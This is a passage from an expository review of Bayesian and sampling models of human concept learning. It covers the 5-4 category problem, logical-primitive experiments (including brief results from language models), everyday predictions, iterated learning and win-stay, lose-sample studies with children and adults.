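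Across all 16 items, the model's predictions at b = 1 have an R² of 0.98 with people's average answers. Two older models do about as well. RULEX, which Nosofsky and his co-authors proposed in 1994, also reaches 0.98. In RULEX, a learner searches for a simple rule and then memorises exceptions to it. Medin and Schaffer's context model reaches 0.96 and uses no rules. In that model, people store the training items and judge a new item by its similarity to them.

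Goodman and colleagues point out that their model has one free parameter, while the others have at least four and the full version of RULEX has nine. Having fewer parameters is an advantage with only 16 averages to fit. But R² here is a squared correlation, which is unaffected by uniform stretching of the predictions. The model's predictions are more extreme than people's answers: it predicts 0.95 for 0000, where people averaged 0.82, and 0.07 for 1111, where they averaged 0.15. Goodman and colleagues attribute the gap to occasional slips in answering, and using a correlation allows for such slips without an explicit second parameter.

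The tie leaves open whether people store rules or examples, because the two accounts can predict the same averages for different reasons. People accepted 0101 as readily as 0001, although 0001 is closer to the prototype 0000. In the Rational Rules model, this happens because the two items differ only in feature 2, the least useful feature. In the context model, it happens because 0101 differs in one feature from two members of A and from no member of B, whereas 0001 differs in one feature from two members of B. Similarly, an average of 0.61 for 1000 could mean that everyone finds it moderately similar to the stored members of A, or that 61% of people have a rule that accepts it.

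### Other categories and seven features

Goodman and colleagues applied the Rational Rules model to several other published experiments. In one, people learned one pair of categories that a weighted sum of the features could separate and another pair that it could not. People made more errors on the first pair, although prototype models predict that it should be easier. The Rational Rules model also made more errors on the first pair, because only the second has a perfect rule with as few as four conditions.

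In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six types of category with three features. People found type I, which depends on one feature, the easiest. Type II, which depends on whether two features match, came next, followed by types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI, which has no useful short rule, was the hardest. At b = 3, the model's error rates for types I to VI are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, but at b = 1, type II becomes harder than types III to V. People show this reversal when the features are hard to perceive separately, and so do rhesus monkeys, but Goodman and colleagues could not say whether the model predicts it for the right reason.

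The parameter b also tracks learning in a category where features 1 and 2 each predict membership moderately well, and whether features 3 and 4 match predicts it perfectly. Early on, people relied on the single features and put the new item 1110 in A 73% of the time. By the end, they relied on the match and put it in A 36% of the time. The model's prediction falls from 0.80 at b = 1 to 0.45 at b = 7. Its R² across all items is 0.69 for early learning and 0.95 for late learning, compared with 0.67 and 0.99 for RULEX. The fit was weaker, at 0.82, for a category with continuous features.

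These categories were hand-picked, and dozens of studies have used the 5-4 problem. In most of them, learners had seen at least half of all possible items before the test. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with seven features and random examples. They showed 47 students drawings of amoeba-like creatures that varied in features such as body shape, fins and nucleus colour. For each species, a student saw three to six members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 possible creatures without feedback.

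On average, the model did better than guessing for each of the 43 sets of examples, even with b = 1 and a fixed 10% rate of slips. Goodman and colleagues then fitted both parameters separately to each of the 140 runs and grouped the answers by predicted probability. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with the predicted probability (R² = 0.97), though fitting each run separately makes a high R² easier to achieve. The researchers reported no fits of RULEX or an exemplar model to these answers, so the experiment extends the model to new conditions but gives no evidence that it is better than its rivals.

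### Which logical words people seem to use

The choice of "and" and "or" as building blocks was an assumption, which Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) tested in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. Their test relied on the preference for short rules, which implies that concepts needing longer rules should be harder to learn. With only "and", "or" and "not", the concept "red or square but not both" needs the long rule "(red and not square) or (square and not red)". If learners had a single operation meaning "one but not both", the rule would be as short as "red or square" and the concept should be no harder to learn. The relative difficulty of concepts is therefore evidence about which operations people combine.

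Piantadosi and colleagues taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people online. Learners had to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". For each set of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size, they marked the ones they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. Over 25 sets, people classified 78% of the objects correctly, compared with 56% for guessing "yes" at the right rate. Each concept had two sequences of sets, and the researchers fitted their models to the answers on one and tested them on the other.

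The table shows some of the results for the concepts that need no quantifiers, meaning words such as "every" or "some".

| Building blocks of the model | Log-likelihood of the test answers (higher is better) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "if … then", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 0.88 |
| Disjunctive normal form, as in Rational Rules | −16,344 | 0.89 |
| "And", "or", "not" in any arrangement | −16,427 | 0.87 |
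| "Not both" alone | −16,816 | 0.84 |
| Same as the first row, without a preference for short rules | −19,122 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to earlier sets (exemplar model) | −23,634 | 0.55 |
| Single features only | −31,671 | 0.54 |

The data cannot distinguish between the four best grammars, which include disjunctive normal form, and their order changed when the researchers repeated the computation. The 2008 grammar is therefore one of several that remain plausible. The results count against some alternatives. "Not both" alone can express every rule in the first row, but it gives the wrong rules short expressions. Horn clauses, a form of "if … then" rule common in artificial intelligence, also did worse than the best grammars.

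The exemplar model did about as well as the rule model on the 5-4 problem, but it predicts these judgments badly. This is much stronger evidence that people use rules than the 5-4 result was. However, the task also encouraged rule use, because every concept was a rule and the instructions told people to look for the meaning of a word. The exemplar model compared whole sets of objects, so its failure does not rule out every theory based on stored examples.

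For the full list of 108 concepts, the best grammar added "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one" to the grammar in the first row of the table. It had an R² of 0.66, against 0.58 without the additions. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects share", made the predictions worse. Piantadosi and colleagues take this as evidence about which concepts come naturally in learning, since people can obviously understand the others. Most learners failed to learn many of the harder concepts and seemed to settle on simpler approximations. Someone learning "blue, and the same shape as another object" might learn only "blue", which gives the right answer most of the time.

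The fitted models treat roughly half of the labels as noise, and they give a label from ten objects back only about a tenth of the weight of a recent one. An ideal learner would do neither, because the labels were always correct and remained visible. People in the number game also seemed to treat examples as weaker evidence than they were.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies used the same answers to test whether a model needs explicit rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models the wudsy task, with the objects described in words. In four experiments, these models fitted people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian models did, although they had no built-in logical operations. On the last quarter of the objects, Google's Gemma-7B was right 84.0% of the time and people were right 83.5% of the time.

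Loo and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the concepts without quantifiers, it classified 93% of the late objects correctly, the same as people, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the concepts, compared with 82% for the most probable rule in the Bayesian model. GPT-4 tended to string together features of earlier positive examples. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learner, human or machine, has found the right rule. These results are still compatible with people using logical operations, and even with language models using them, since the models could have acquired something like logical operations from text full of words like "and", "or" and "every".

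The hybrid method that Lake and colleagues used for the number game also improves predictions here. They trained a network to imitate a version of the best 2016 Bayesian model and then tuned it on people's answers. On the test sequences, the log-likelihood rose from −79,023 for the 2016 model to −69,424 for the tuned network. The test sequences involve the same concepts as the training sequences, but tuning also helped on 11 concepts whose answers it had not used, which suggests that the network learned more than how people respond to particular concepts. A network trained on the human answers alone scored −106,926, far below the 2016 model.

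The tuned network's behavior suggests that people prefer even simpler rules than the Bayesian prior implies. When the concept was "the largest blue object in the set", for example, some people accepted a blue object that was not the largest. Lake and colleagues found a similar shift when they tuned the Rational Rules model on new data for four of Shepard's categories. People relied on single features more than the model's prior predicts. In both tasks the rule-based model is a good starting point, but its grammar does not fully capture which rules people find simple.

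### Thirty thousand samples and one rule

The grammar can produce infinitely many rules, so Goodman and colleagues could not compute the posterior exactly. They estimated it with a random search that starts from one rule, repeatedly rebuilds part of it, and accepts or rejects each change according to the prior and the likelihood. Each run took 30,000 samples, and most of the published figures are averages of five runs. Goodman and colleagues suggest, however, that each person ends up with only one or a few rules drawn from the posterior.

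The two numbers are compatible because, if people hold each rule with its posterior probability, many people with one rule each give the same average answers as the full posterior. Goodman and colleagues find it intuitively plausible that people keep so few rules, and note that this would save memory. They also cite evidence from individual answers, but leave open how a person would arrive at a rule with the right probability.

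Results from Piantadosi and colleagues also suggest that a short list could be enough. In the learning curves they computed, ten or fewer rules held nearly all the posterior weight at any moment, so a person considering those rules would lose almost nothing by ignoring the rest. But the researchers found these rules with 250,000 steps of random search for each amount of data, and a person would have to find them with far less work.

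## Answer patterns of single individuals

Accounts that predict the same group averages can predict different pairs of answers from a single person. The table shows this for the three-hypothesis example, in which people who have seen the number 16 judge whether 10 and 20 belong.

Under probability matching, people give each answer with a frequency equal to its probability, instead of always giving the most probable one. If they do this separately for each number, 6.5% of them will accept 10 and reject 20, a pair of answers that nobody gives under hypothesis sampling.

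| Accepts 10? | Accepts 20? | Each answer matched separately | One sampled hypothesis | Full average, likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.0% | 73.5% | 100% |
| No | Yes | 24.1% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.3% | 8.8% | 0% |

Two questions make a weak test, because people sometimes press the wrong key or lose track. Suppose people give the opposite of their intended answer 9% of the time. People who hold one rule will then accept 10 and reject 20 in 6.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for people who match each answer separately. An experimenter would need several hundred participants to tell these figures apart. Asking each person more questions is easier, since a rule determines all of that person's answers.

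### Seven answers from each learner

In 1994 Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley collected data of this kind for the 5-4 problem. They trained more than 100 people on the nine items described earlier, then asked them to assign each of seven new items to category A or B. Seven answers can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and for 36 of these, the published results give the proportion of people who produced them. Goodman and colleagues later used these proportions to test their Rational Rules model on individuals.

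In Goodman and colleagues' benchmark model, each person answers every item independently, choosing A with a probability equal to the group's rate for that item. Separate probability matching cannot fit the averages better than this, because the benchmark reproduces all seven exactly. Yet it explained only 24% of the variation in how common the answer patterns were (R² = 0.24). Goodman and colleagues then assumed that each person holds one rule drawn from the posterior and makes errors on 9% of answers. With b = 4, this model reached an R² of 0.85. RULEX, in which people find a simple rule and memorise exceptions, reached 0.86 but had several more free parameters.

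The rule f1 = 0 shows where the difference comes from. It puts 0110, 0111 and 0000 in A and the other four new items in B. If people answered each item separately at the group's rates, 2.9% of them would produce this pattern. Someone who holds the rule but makes errors on 9% of answers would produce it 52% of the time. If 23% of learners hold the rule, which is the rule's posterior probability at b = 1, about 12% of people should produce the pattern.

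Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) report in *One and Done?* that an ideal learner, which averages over all the rules using the full posterior, predicts individuals' answer patterns poorly, even with an allowance for slips.

Sampled rules and RULEX both predict one pattern too rarely. It puts 0110, 0000 and 1100 in A and the other four items in B. This matches the majority's answer to each of the seven items, and also the likelier answer under the full model at b = 1. Learners would give this pattern if they averaged over all the rules and always chose the likelier category, or if they compared each new item with remembered ones and paid most attention to features 1 and 3. A minority of the learners may have done one or the other.

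The near-tie with RULEX further limits the conclusion. In RULEX, people also end up with different rules, but they find them through a search that doesn't use posterior probabilities. The patterns are therefore good evidence that most learners answered from one rule or a few, but much weaker evidence that the probability of a person holding a rule equals that rule's posterior probability.

In the experiment with amoeba-like creatures, each student classified 128 creatures per species, which makes it possible to examine the answers of single students. One student saw three members and two non-members. The rule f1 = 1 sorted all five correctly but agreed with only 50% of the student's later answers, while the rule f5 = 0 got one of the five wrong but agreed with 97%. A learner who weighed all the rules by their posteriors would be unlikely to rely so heavily on feature 5, whereas a learner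 who draws a single rule will sometimes draw a second-best one. Another student's answers were harder to match to a single rule. The best of the model's leading rules, "f1 = 1 or f7 = 1", agreed with 88% of them, and several others agreed almost as often.

Asking one person the same question repeatedly can show whether individual answers vary as much as the group's. If a group splits 60 to 40 on an item, a person who matched that probability afresh each time would have less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Lamberts in which people classified new items over many blocks. Each person's answers varied far less than the group average would imply. This is evidence against probability matching, and equally against drawing a fresh rule for every question. It does not favor rules in particular, because a learner who consulted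 a stable memory of examples, or the full posterior, could be just as consistent.

### Life spans, films and pharaohs

Evidence from everyday predictions produced a sharper dispute. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict a total from a part, such as the age to which a 39-year-old man will live, or the total takings of a film that has made $40 million so far. More than 125 people responded for each of the eight quantities, and each person made one guess per quantity.

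Here the hypotheses are the possible totals T, and the prior is the distribution of totals in the world. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people come upon a case at a random point, so that every value of t from zero to T is equally likely. The likelihood is then 1/T for any T of at least t, which is the size principle again:

P(T | t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T

The predicted guess is the median of this posterior, and its form depends on the prior. Film takings roughly follow a power law, P(T) ∝ T^(−γ), in which a few films earn very large sums. The median is then 2^(1/γ) × t, so people should multiply t by a constant. With γ = 1.5, a film that has taken $40 million should reach about $63 million. For the reigns of pharaohs, the assumed prior was an Erlang distribution, P(T) ∝ T × e^(−T/β), and the median is t + β ln 2, so people should add a constant to t. Life spans follow a bell-shaped curve, so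 the guess should stay near the average until t approaches it.

The median guesses closely followed these different forms. The pharaohs were a partial exception. The true distribution of reigns fitted the guesses poorly, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted β to the guesses instead. Even so, the obvious interpretation was that ordinary people know the distributions of cake-baking times and poem lengths accurately and reason from them almost perfectly.

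Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) borrowed the title *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* for a critique showing how little each person would need to know. In their model, MinK, a person recalls k instances, discards those smaller than the observed value t, and reports the smallest one left. If none is left, she guesses a fixed proportion g above t. For example, someone who recalls a 5-line and a 12-line poem and hears line 7 of a new one guesses 12 lines. If she hears line 20 instead, and g is 0.3, she guesses 26.

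With k = 2, MinK's simulated group medians were closer to the human medians than the Bayesian model's predictions were for six of the eight quantities. Its worst failure was predicting a life span of 125 years for a man already aged 96, but lowering g to 0.03 for life spans removed this error. Mozer and colleagues also checked whether their simulated people disagreed with one another more than real people do. They didn't have the individual answers, so they used the uncertainty of the group medians as a stand-in. By that measure, real people varied at least as much as the simulated ones.

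A Bayesian could reply that MinK only describes how people carry out the calculation. Mozer and colleagues anticipated this and answered that it depends on k, the number of instances each person recalls. They would not have counted sampling as a different theory if people had needed about twenty instances each. Someone who can recall twenty poems has a fair idea of how long poems are, and her reasoning approximates the Bayesian calculation. If each person can recall only two, the medians are accurate because they pool the answers of many people who individually know little about how long poems are.

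This argument is convincing if the person knows only two instances, but less so if she remembers many and happens to consult two for each question. In that case she knows much more about poems than any single answer shows, and consulting twenty instances instead of two would only make her answers more precise. We cannot distinguish these cases from one guess per person.

### Chains of linked predictions

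Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, answered with an experiment in which 35 people each made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. After the first question about a quantity, the computer chose each new value of t at random between zero and the person's previous answer about that quantity. Psychologists call this procedure iterated learning.

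The two accounts predict very different chains. A person in MinK who remembers two life spans, 70 and 89, says 89 when asked about a man of 83. The next age, t, is then chosen at random between 0 and 89. With a probability of 79% it is below 70, and she says 70. After that she is never asked about anyone older than 70, so her answer stays at 70. If a person instead draws each answer from a Bayesian posterior, her answers keep varying, and their distribution eventually matches her prior, wherever the chain began. Once her totals follow the prior, they keep following it. This is because her likelihood assumes that t is chosen at random below the total, which is how it is chosen, so a new total drawn from the posterior also follows the prior.

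Starting values stopped affecting people's chains within one to four trials. Lewandowsky and colleagues then used the last ten predictions in each chain to measure how steeply a person's answers rose with t. They analysed six quantities, leaving out waiting times, whose true distribution is unknown, and the length of marriages, which differs between the two countries where they ran the study.

| Quantity | Average slope in people | People with a slope of zero or less (of 35) | MinK simulations with zero slope | Error of Bayesian sampling | Error of MinK with two instances |
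|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 0.86 | 1 | 77% | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.82 | 3 | 94% | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Poem length | 0.65 | 3 | 97% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Cake baking | 0.22 | 5 | 99% | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Life span | 0.22 | 9 | 100% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Film running time | 0.13 | 16 | 100% | 10.7 | 18.6 |

The errors compare the predicted spread of answers with the spread across all 35 people's combined answers, in the units of each quantity. MinK does slightly better on two of the six quantities. The slopes are more informative because they come from individuals. Slips would scatter a person's answers without making them rise with t, but for film takings 34 of the 35 people had rising answers. Life spans and running times do little to distinguish the models, since a Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior also gives nearly constant answers over most of the range.

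The theory would still fail with a different rule for combining the instances. Someone who picked at random among a few fixed instances would keep giving the same few numbers, and someone who averaged them would settle on a constant, as in MinK. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that MinK's predictions get worse as a person learns more instances, because the smallest instance above t moves closer to t. A person who knew every poem would always predict that a poem ends at the current line.

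They grant, however, that one kind of model with few instances could still fit the data. A person might have a large store of instances, retrieve a few for each question, and choose one of those above t with probability proportional to 1/T. In this experiment, that person's answers would look like those of someone who draws from the full posterior. The chains therefore refute the claim that people know only two instances, but people may still use only two to answer each question.

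People might draw an answer from the posterior or report a fixed value, such as its median. Vul and colleagues favour drawing because the guesses in the original study were spread about as widely as the posterior itself. The match is close overall, though guesses about life spans were too tightly bunched. But each person guessed only once, so the spread across people doesn't show whether one person's answers would vary in the same way. The errors in the table have the same weakness because they pool the participants.

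The chains for film takings offer slightly better evidence. Someone with a pure power-law prior who always reported the median would multiply t by a constant less than 2, and the next t would on average be half her answer. Her predictions would therefore shrink towards zero along the chain. People's predictions instead settled into a distribution resembling that of real takings. A different prior combined with a fixed way of answering might also avoid the shrinkage, and Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that judgments alone are not enough to identify both the prior and how people turn it into an answer.

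### Second guesses and correlated samples

In 2008, Vul and Pashler tested whether a person's answers vary by asking people general-knowledge questions and then asking them for a second guess. Steegen (2014) recounts that averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, as averaging a crowd's estimates does. Vul and Pashler concluded that people sample their answers from an internal probability distribution.

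The benefit depends on how far the two guesses err independently. Suppose a person's guesses are off by B on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ around that, and the random parts of her two guesses have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared errors are

one guess: B² + σ²

average of two: B² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With B and σ both equal to 10, one guess has an expected squared error of 200. The average of two guesses has an expected squared error of 150 if their random parts are independent and 180 if the correlation between those parts is 0.6. Someone who reported the median of a fixed distribution both times would gain nothing from averaging, since her σ would be zero. The gain therefore shows that something varies between guesses, but what varies need not be a sample, because careless rounding around a fixed best estimate would also produce a gain.

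Vul and colleagues describe the errors of repeated guesses as independent, but other researchers think successive samples resemble one another. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) proposed the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, a model in which the mind cannot access the posterior directly and can only generate hypotheses one after another. In the long run, each hypothesis comes up with a frequency equal to its posterior probability, but each new hypothesis tends to lie near the last. For example, a person estimating the number of dots in a cloud they have just seen might think of 24, then 25, then 23.

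Every kind of answer comes from the same short run of samples. An estimate is their average or the latest one. A person asked whether there are more than 25 dots chooses the side with more of the samples, and their confidence is the proportion on that side. Slower responses reflect more samples. To give a 60% interval, someone with five samples can order them and give the second and fourth. Short runs of similar samples also cover too little of the posterior, which would help explain why people's intervals are usually too narrow. An answer to an earlier question can influence the next one, as in experiments where an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it.

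Zhu and colleagues aim to explain the direction of many such effects and do not offer a precise fit to any one task. Correlated samples are useful here mainly because they connect the two accounts in the opening table. Suppose that after judging 10, a person keeps her hypothesis with a probability of one half, and otherwise draws a new one before judging 20. She will accept 10 and reject 20 in 3.2% of cases and accept both in 5.6%, halfway between the values in the two columns. In the real model, a new hypothesis lies near the old one, but this simpler version shows that "one sample per person" and "one sample per answer" are ends of a scale.

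People seem to be at different points on the scale in different tasks. Lamberts's learners kept giving the same answers over many blocks, while people making everyday predictions did not seem to rely on a few fixed instances. Practice may explain some of this difference. Learners in category experiments usually train until they can sort the examples accurately, and a rule that has worked is easy to keep, whereas people don't practise predicting the total takings of an unnamed film.

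### Slips, different priors and noisy calculation

Variation alone does not establish sampling, because other theories also predict it. The easiest alternative to test is that people make slips, such as pressing the wrong key. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reverse their preference on about 25% of repeated trials when choosing between gambles of similar value. When one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, people were inconsistent only 2.4% of the time in one experiment the paper reviews and 5.5% in another. Slips should be about equally common in both situations, so most of the inconsistency must arise while people are working out which gamble they prefer. The seven-item patterns are also evidence against slips, because slips around one shared set of answers would produce near misses of that set, not the complete patterns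 of several different rules.

It is harder to rule out that people answer differently because they have different priors. Suppose everyone reasons from a full posterior and gives the likelier answer. After the example 16, someone who strongly expects multiples of 4 will accept 20 and reject 10 every time. With the right mix of priors in the population, the pairs of answers will be exactly those that hypothesis sampling would produce. People do differ in their assumptions. Navarro and colleagues found this when they measured how strongly each person applied the size principle.

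The design of the category experiments makes this explanation more plausible. The experimenters varied which physical feature served as f1, f2 and so on, so that a striking feature would not distort the averages. If everyone preferred rules about colour, some people would therefore seem to hold a rule about f1 and others a rule about f3. This shared preference could look like a variety of sampled rules, even if nobody chose a rule at random. Teaching the same people several categories would distinguish the two explanations, because someone with a favourite feature should return to it, while someone who samples should switch between features as the evidence changes. The students in the amoeba experiment each learned several species, but Goodman and colleagues analysed each run separately.

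Asking a person the same question repeatedly better distinguishes hypothesis sampling from differences in priors when her answers vary. A person with a stable prior and a fixed way of answering would not reverse her choice between the same two gambles or revise an estimate without new information. Different priors are therefore a poor explanation of second guesses. They can explain Lamberts's consistent learners well, however, so they remain a serious alternative to hypothesis sampling for rule-based categories.

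A full posterior calculated with noise is the hardest alternative to rule out. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people combined several visual cues to decide between categories and, without being told, saw exactly the same trials more than once. Repeating a trial separates a consistent bias, which produces the same error each time, from random variation. After allowing for noise in perception and in responding, about two thirds of the departure from the ideal learner was random. But the model behind this analysis added a small random error to the log-likelihood of every category after every cue, so it describes a noisy calculation over all the hypotheses, with no sampling.

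Sanborn and colleagues nevertheless favour sampling because of the form of the noise. Errors in people's estimates include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and they remain correlated over long stretches of trials. Samplers that mostly take small steps and occasionally take large ones produce both features. These features rule out the simplest noisy calculation, in which errors are independent and normally distributed, but a calculation with slowly drifting errors would be harder to reject.

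For rules, answer patterns cannot show how many hypotheses a learner weighed before adopting one. A learner could compute the posterior of every rule, add an independent random number to the logarithm of each posterior, and adopt the rule with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, she adopts each rule with a probability equal to its posterior. Her seven answers will then have the same statistics as those of a person who drew one rule from the posterior and never considered another. If she adds new random numbers before each question, she will behave like someone who draws a fresh rule every time. Answer patterns can therefore still show whether the randomness enters once per learner or once per answer.

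## Experiments that show examples one at a time

Experimenters can test whether people carry only a few hypotheses forward by asking for a judgment after each example, or by giving two groups the same examples in different orders. An ideal learner who treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, reaches the same final posterior in either order. A learner with few hypotheses may drop the right one early and be unable to get it back, so the order can change their final judgment.

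The order of examples can affect people's judgments even if their memory is not small, because they may reasonably suspect that the world has changed since the first examples. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, give the case of a bakery that hires a new pastry chef. An ideal learner should then rely more on the latest pastries than on earlier ones. Extra weight on recent examples could therefore reflect either a small memory or a suspicion that the world has changed. Extra weight on early examples is harder to explain by such a suspicion, since a learner who expects change should not trust old evidence more than new. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) predicts that order can also matter when people build new concepts from ones they have already learned.

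### Keeping a hypothesis or drawing a new one

The simplest learner with a small memory holds one hypothesis at a time. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Sequential Algorithm for Approximating Bayesian Inference*, proved that a population of such learners can still match the posterior after every example. Their algorithm, which they later named win-stay, lose-sample, has three steps:

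1. Before any examples, draw one hypothesis from the prior.
2. When an example x arrives, keep the current hypothesis h with probability c × P(x | h).
3. Otherwise, draw a hypothesis from the new posterior, which takes x into account. The draw may bring back the old hypothesis.

The constant c is the same for every hypothesis and small enough that no probability in step 2 exceeds 1. The learner here draws her next hypothesis from a posterior that reflects every example so far, whereas in the theories of the 1960s a learner who made an error drew from a fixed pool.

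The proof is short. Let X stand for the earlier examples, and let P(x | X) be the probability of the new example, averaged over the hypotheses by their posterior weights. Suppose the share of people holding each hypothesis h equals P(h | X). A fraction c × P(x | X) of the population keeps its hypotheses and the rest draw again, so the new share holding h is

c P(x | h) P(h | X) + [1 − c P(x | X)] P(h | X, x)

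= c P(x | X) P(h | X, x) + [1 − c P(x | X)] P(h | X, x)

= P(h | X, x)

In the first line, the first term represents the people who kept h, and the second represents those who drew it. The second line follows from Bayes' rule, by which P(x | h) P(h | X) equals P(x | X) P(h | X, x). Everyone starts with a draw from the prior, so the match holds after each example.

We can check this using the number task with three hypotheses. Suppose 3,400 people have seen 16, and the numbers of them who hold the hypotheses "even numbers", "multiples of four" and "powers of two" are in the ratio 3 : 6 : 25. They now see 8, which has likelihoods of 1/50, 1/25 and 1/6 under these hypotheses, so c can be as large as 6. With c = 6, 720 people draw again, and the number of people holding each hypothesis changes as follows.

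| Hypothesis | People holding it after 16 | Chance of keeping it | Keep it | Draw it | People holding it after 8 | Posterior after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 300 | 12% | 36 | 10 | 46 | 0.01 |
| Multiples of four | 600 | 24% | 144 | 39 | 183 | 0.05 |
| Powers of two | 2,500 | 100% | 2,500 | 672 | 3,172 | 0.93 |

If everyone instead drew a new hypothesis after each example, which is called independent sampling, the same share of people would end up with each hypothesis, but individual changes of mind would differ. At c = 6, 20% of people change hypotheses under win-stay, lose-sample, and nobody abandons the powers of two. Under independent sampling, 30% change, including about 170 people who held the powers of two and had just seen another power of two.

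Setting c = 1 makes the algorithm easier to use, because the learner needs to know only how probable her own hypothesis made the example. It also makes the algorithm hard to detect in the number game. Someone whose hypothesis is powers of two would reconsider five times out of six after seeing 8, because each of the six numbers in that set has only a 1/6 chance of being drawn. Overall, 29% of people would change their hypothesis, almost as many as under independent sampling. A good test needs events that the correct hypothesis makes highly probable.

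### Children and adults guess about blocks

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, ran such tests with preschool children and undergraduates. In their first experiment, 36 children and 60 adults learned about red and yellow blocks that might light up when they touched. Participants guessed what would happen if two red blocks bumped together, then two yellow blocks, then one of each. Each of the 16 possible combinations of answers was a hypothesis. The experimenter then bumped a red block into a yellow one. In one condition only the yellow block lit up, and in the other both did. Either result ruled out 12 of the 16. Participants then guessed again about the red pair and the yellow pair.

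The proportion of people choosing each hypothesis closely followed the posterior, with correlations of 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults. Independent sampling and win-stay, lose-sample both predict this, but they make different predictions about people whose first guesses fit the demonstration. Independent sampling predicts that 42% of those children and 62% of those adults would change their answers, but only 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults did. Win-stay, lose-sample predicts no changes if the blocks always behave predictably, so under that algorithm the few changes must come from forgetting, inattention, or a suspicion that the blocks were unreliable.

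The second experiment used a machine that turned on a toy helicopter. Participants saw red blocks activate the machine on five of six tries, green blocks on three of six and blue blocks on one of six. They then saw a white block that had lost its coloured sleeve, and guessed the sleeve's colour before and after each of four demonstrations. Half the participants saw the machine turn on once and then stay off three times, while the others saw it stay off once and then turn on three times.

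The algorithms make very different predictions about individuals here. At the start, 60% of the adults guessed green, 25% red and 15% blue. Suppose an adult guesses blue and the machine stays off, as it usually does for blue blocks. Under win-stay, lose-sample with c = 1, she keeps blue with probability 5/6 and otherwise draws a new guess, which may also be blue, so she repeats her guess 88% of the time. Under independent sampling, she repeats it only 27% of the time, because green is still the most probable colour.

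Bonawitz and colleagues compared the predicted and observed rates of switching, and calculated the probability of the whole series of guesses under each algorithm. The table gives their results when they fitted the priors and activation rates to the group's answers. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Participants | Correlation with switching: win-stay, lose-sample | Correlation with switching: independent sampling | Log-likelihood: win-stay, lose-sample | Log-likelihood: independent sampling |
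|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 adults | 0.81 | 0.58 | −215 | −251 |
| 40 children, one experimenter | 0.61 | 0.61 | −217 | −197 |
| 40 children, a new experimenter each time | 0.79 | 0.67 | −172 | −200 |

The children in the middle row switched too often for win-stay, lose-sample. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that a child who hears the same adult repeat a question concludes that her last answer was wrong. They ran a third experiment in which a different adult, who supposedly had never seen the block, asked after each demonstration. The children then switched less, and win-stay, lose-sample became the better fit. The explanation is reasonable and they tested it directly, but the result also means that the way an experimenter asks can determine which algorithm a child appears to use. The fits to the children's individual guesses are also modest. Choosing colours at random would score about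 −220 over 200 guesses, or −176 if the 40 first guesses do not count.

Another experiment tested whether people redraw using all the evidence or only the latest. Twenty adults online saw the machine turn on eight times in a row, stay off twice, and turn on twice more. More than 90% guessed red by the fourth demonstration, and they continued to do so through the two failures. The group's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the predictions of the full posterior, 0.72 with those of a version of the algorithm that always redraws from the original prior, and 0.05 with those of a version that uses only the last two demonstrations.

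These 20 people were even more stable than the full posterior implies. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated the starting weights at 75% green, 17% red and 8% blue. With these weights and the demonstrated activation rates, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of 0.64 after four activations and 0.60 after the two failures. A population using win-stay, lose-sample would match those figures. The gap is easy to miss because the correlation is high. Adults in the earlier experiment had also converged faster than the model, perhaps because they assumed the experimenter was trying to teach them something.

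The experiments provide good evidence that people don't make an independent draw after every example, but less evidence that they hold a single hypothesis. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated one prior for each group from its members' first guesses, so, as in the category experiments, differences between people's priors could produce the same pattern. Someone who weighed all three colours but expected blue from the start would say "blue" and say it again after a demonstration that favoured blue. Measuring how strongly each person believed her first guess would help distinguish the two accounts.

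The tasks also required little memory. The experimenters listed the three colours, and cards or slides recording each demonstration stayed in view. Win-stay, lose-sample saves effort by drawing a new hypothesis only when the current one does badly, but each new draw depends on everything the learner has seen. These experiments do not show whether learners could redraw from memory.

### Particles and the stray 31

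A learner might hold several hypotheses instead of one. A particle filter is an algorithm that maintains a fixed number of hypotheses, or particles, in four steps:

1. Draw the starting particles from the prior.
2. When an example arrives, weight each particle by the likelihood of the example.
3. Draw a new set of the same size from the weighted particles. Strong hypotheses may appear several times, and weak ones may disappear.
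4. In many versions, alter some particles so that new hypotheses can enter.

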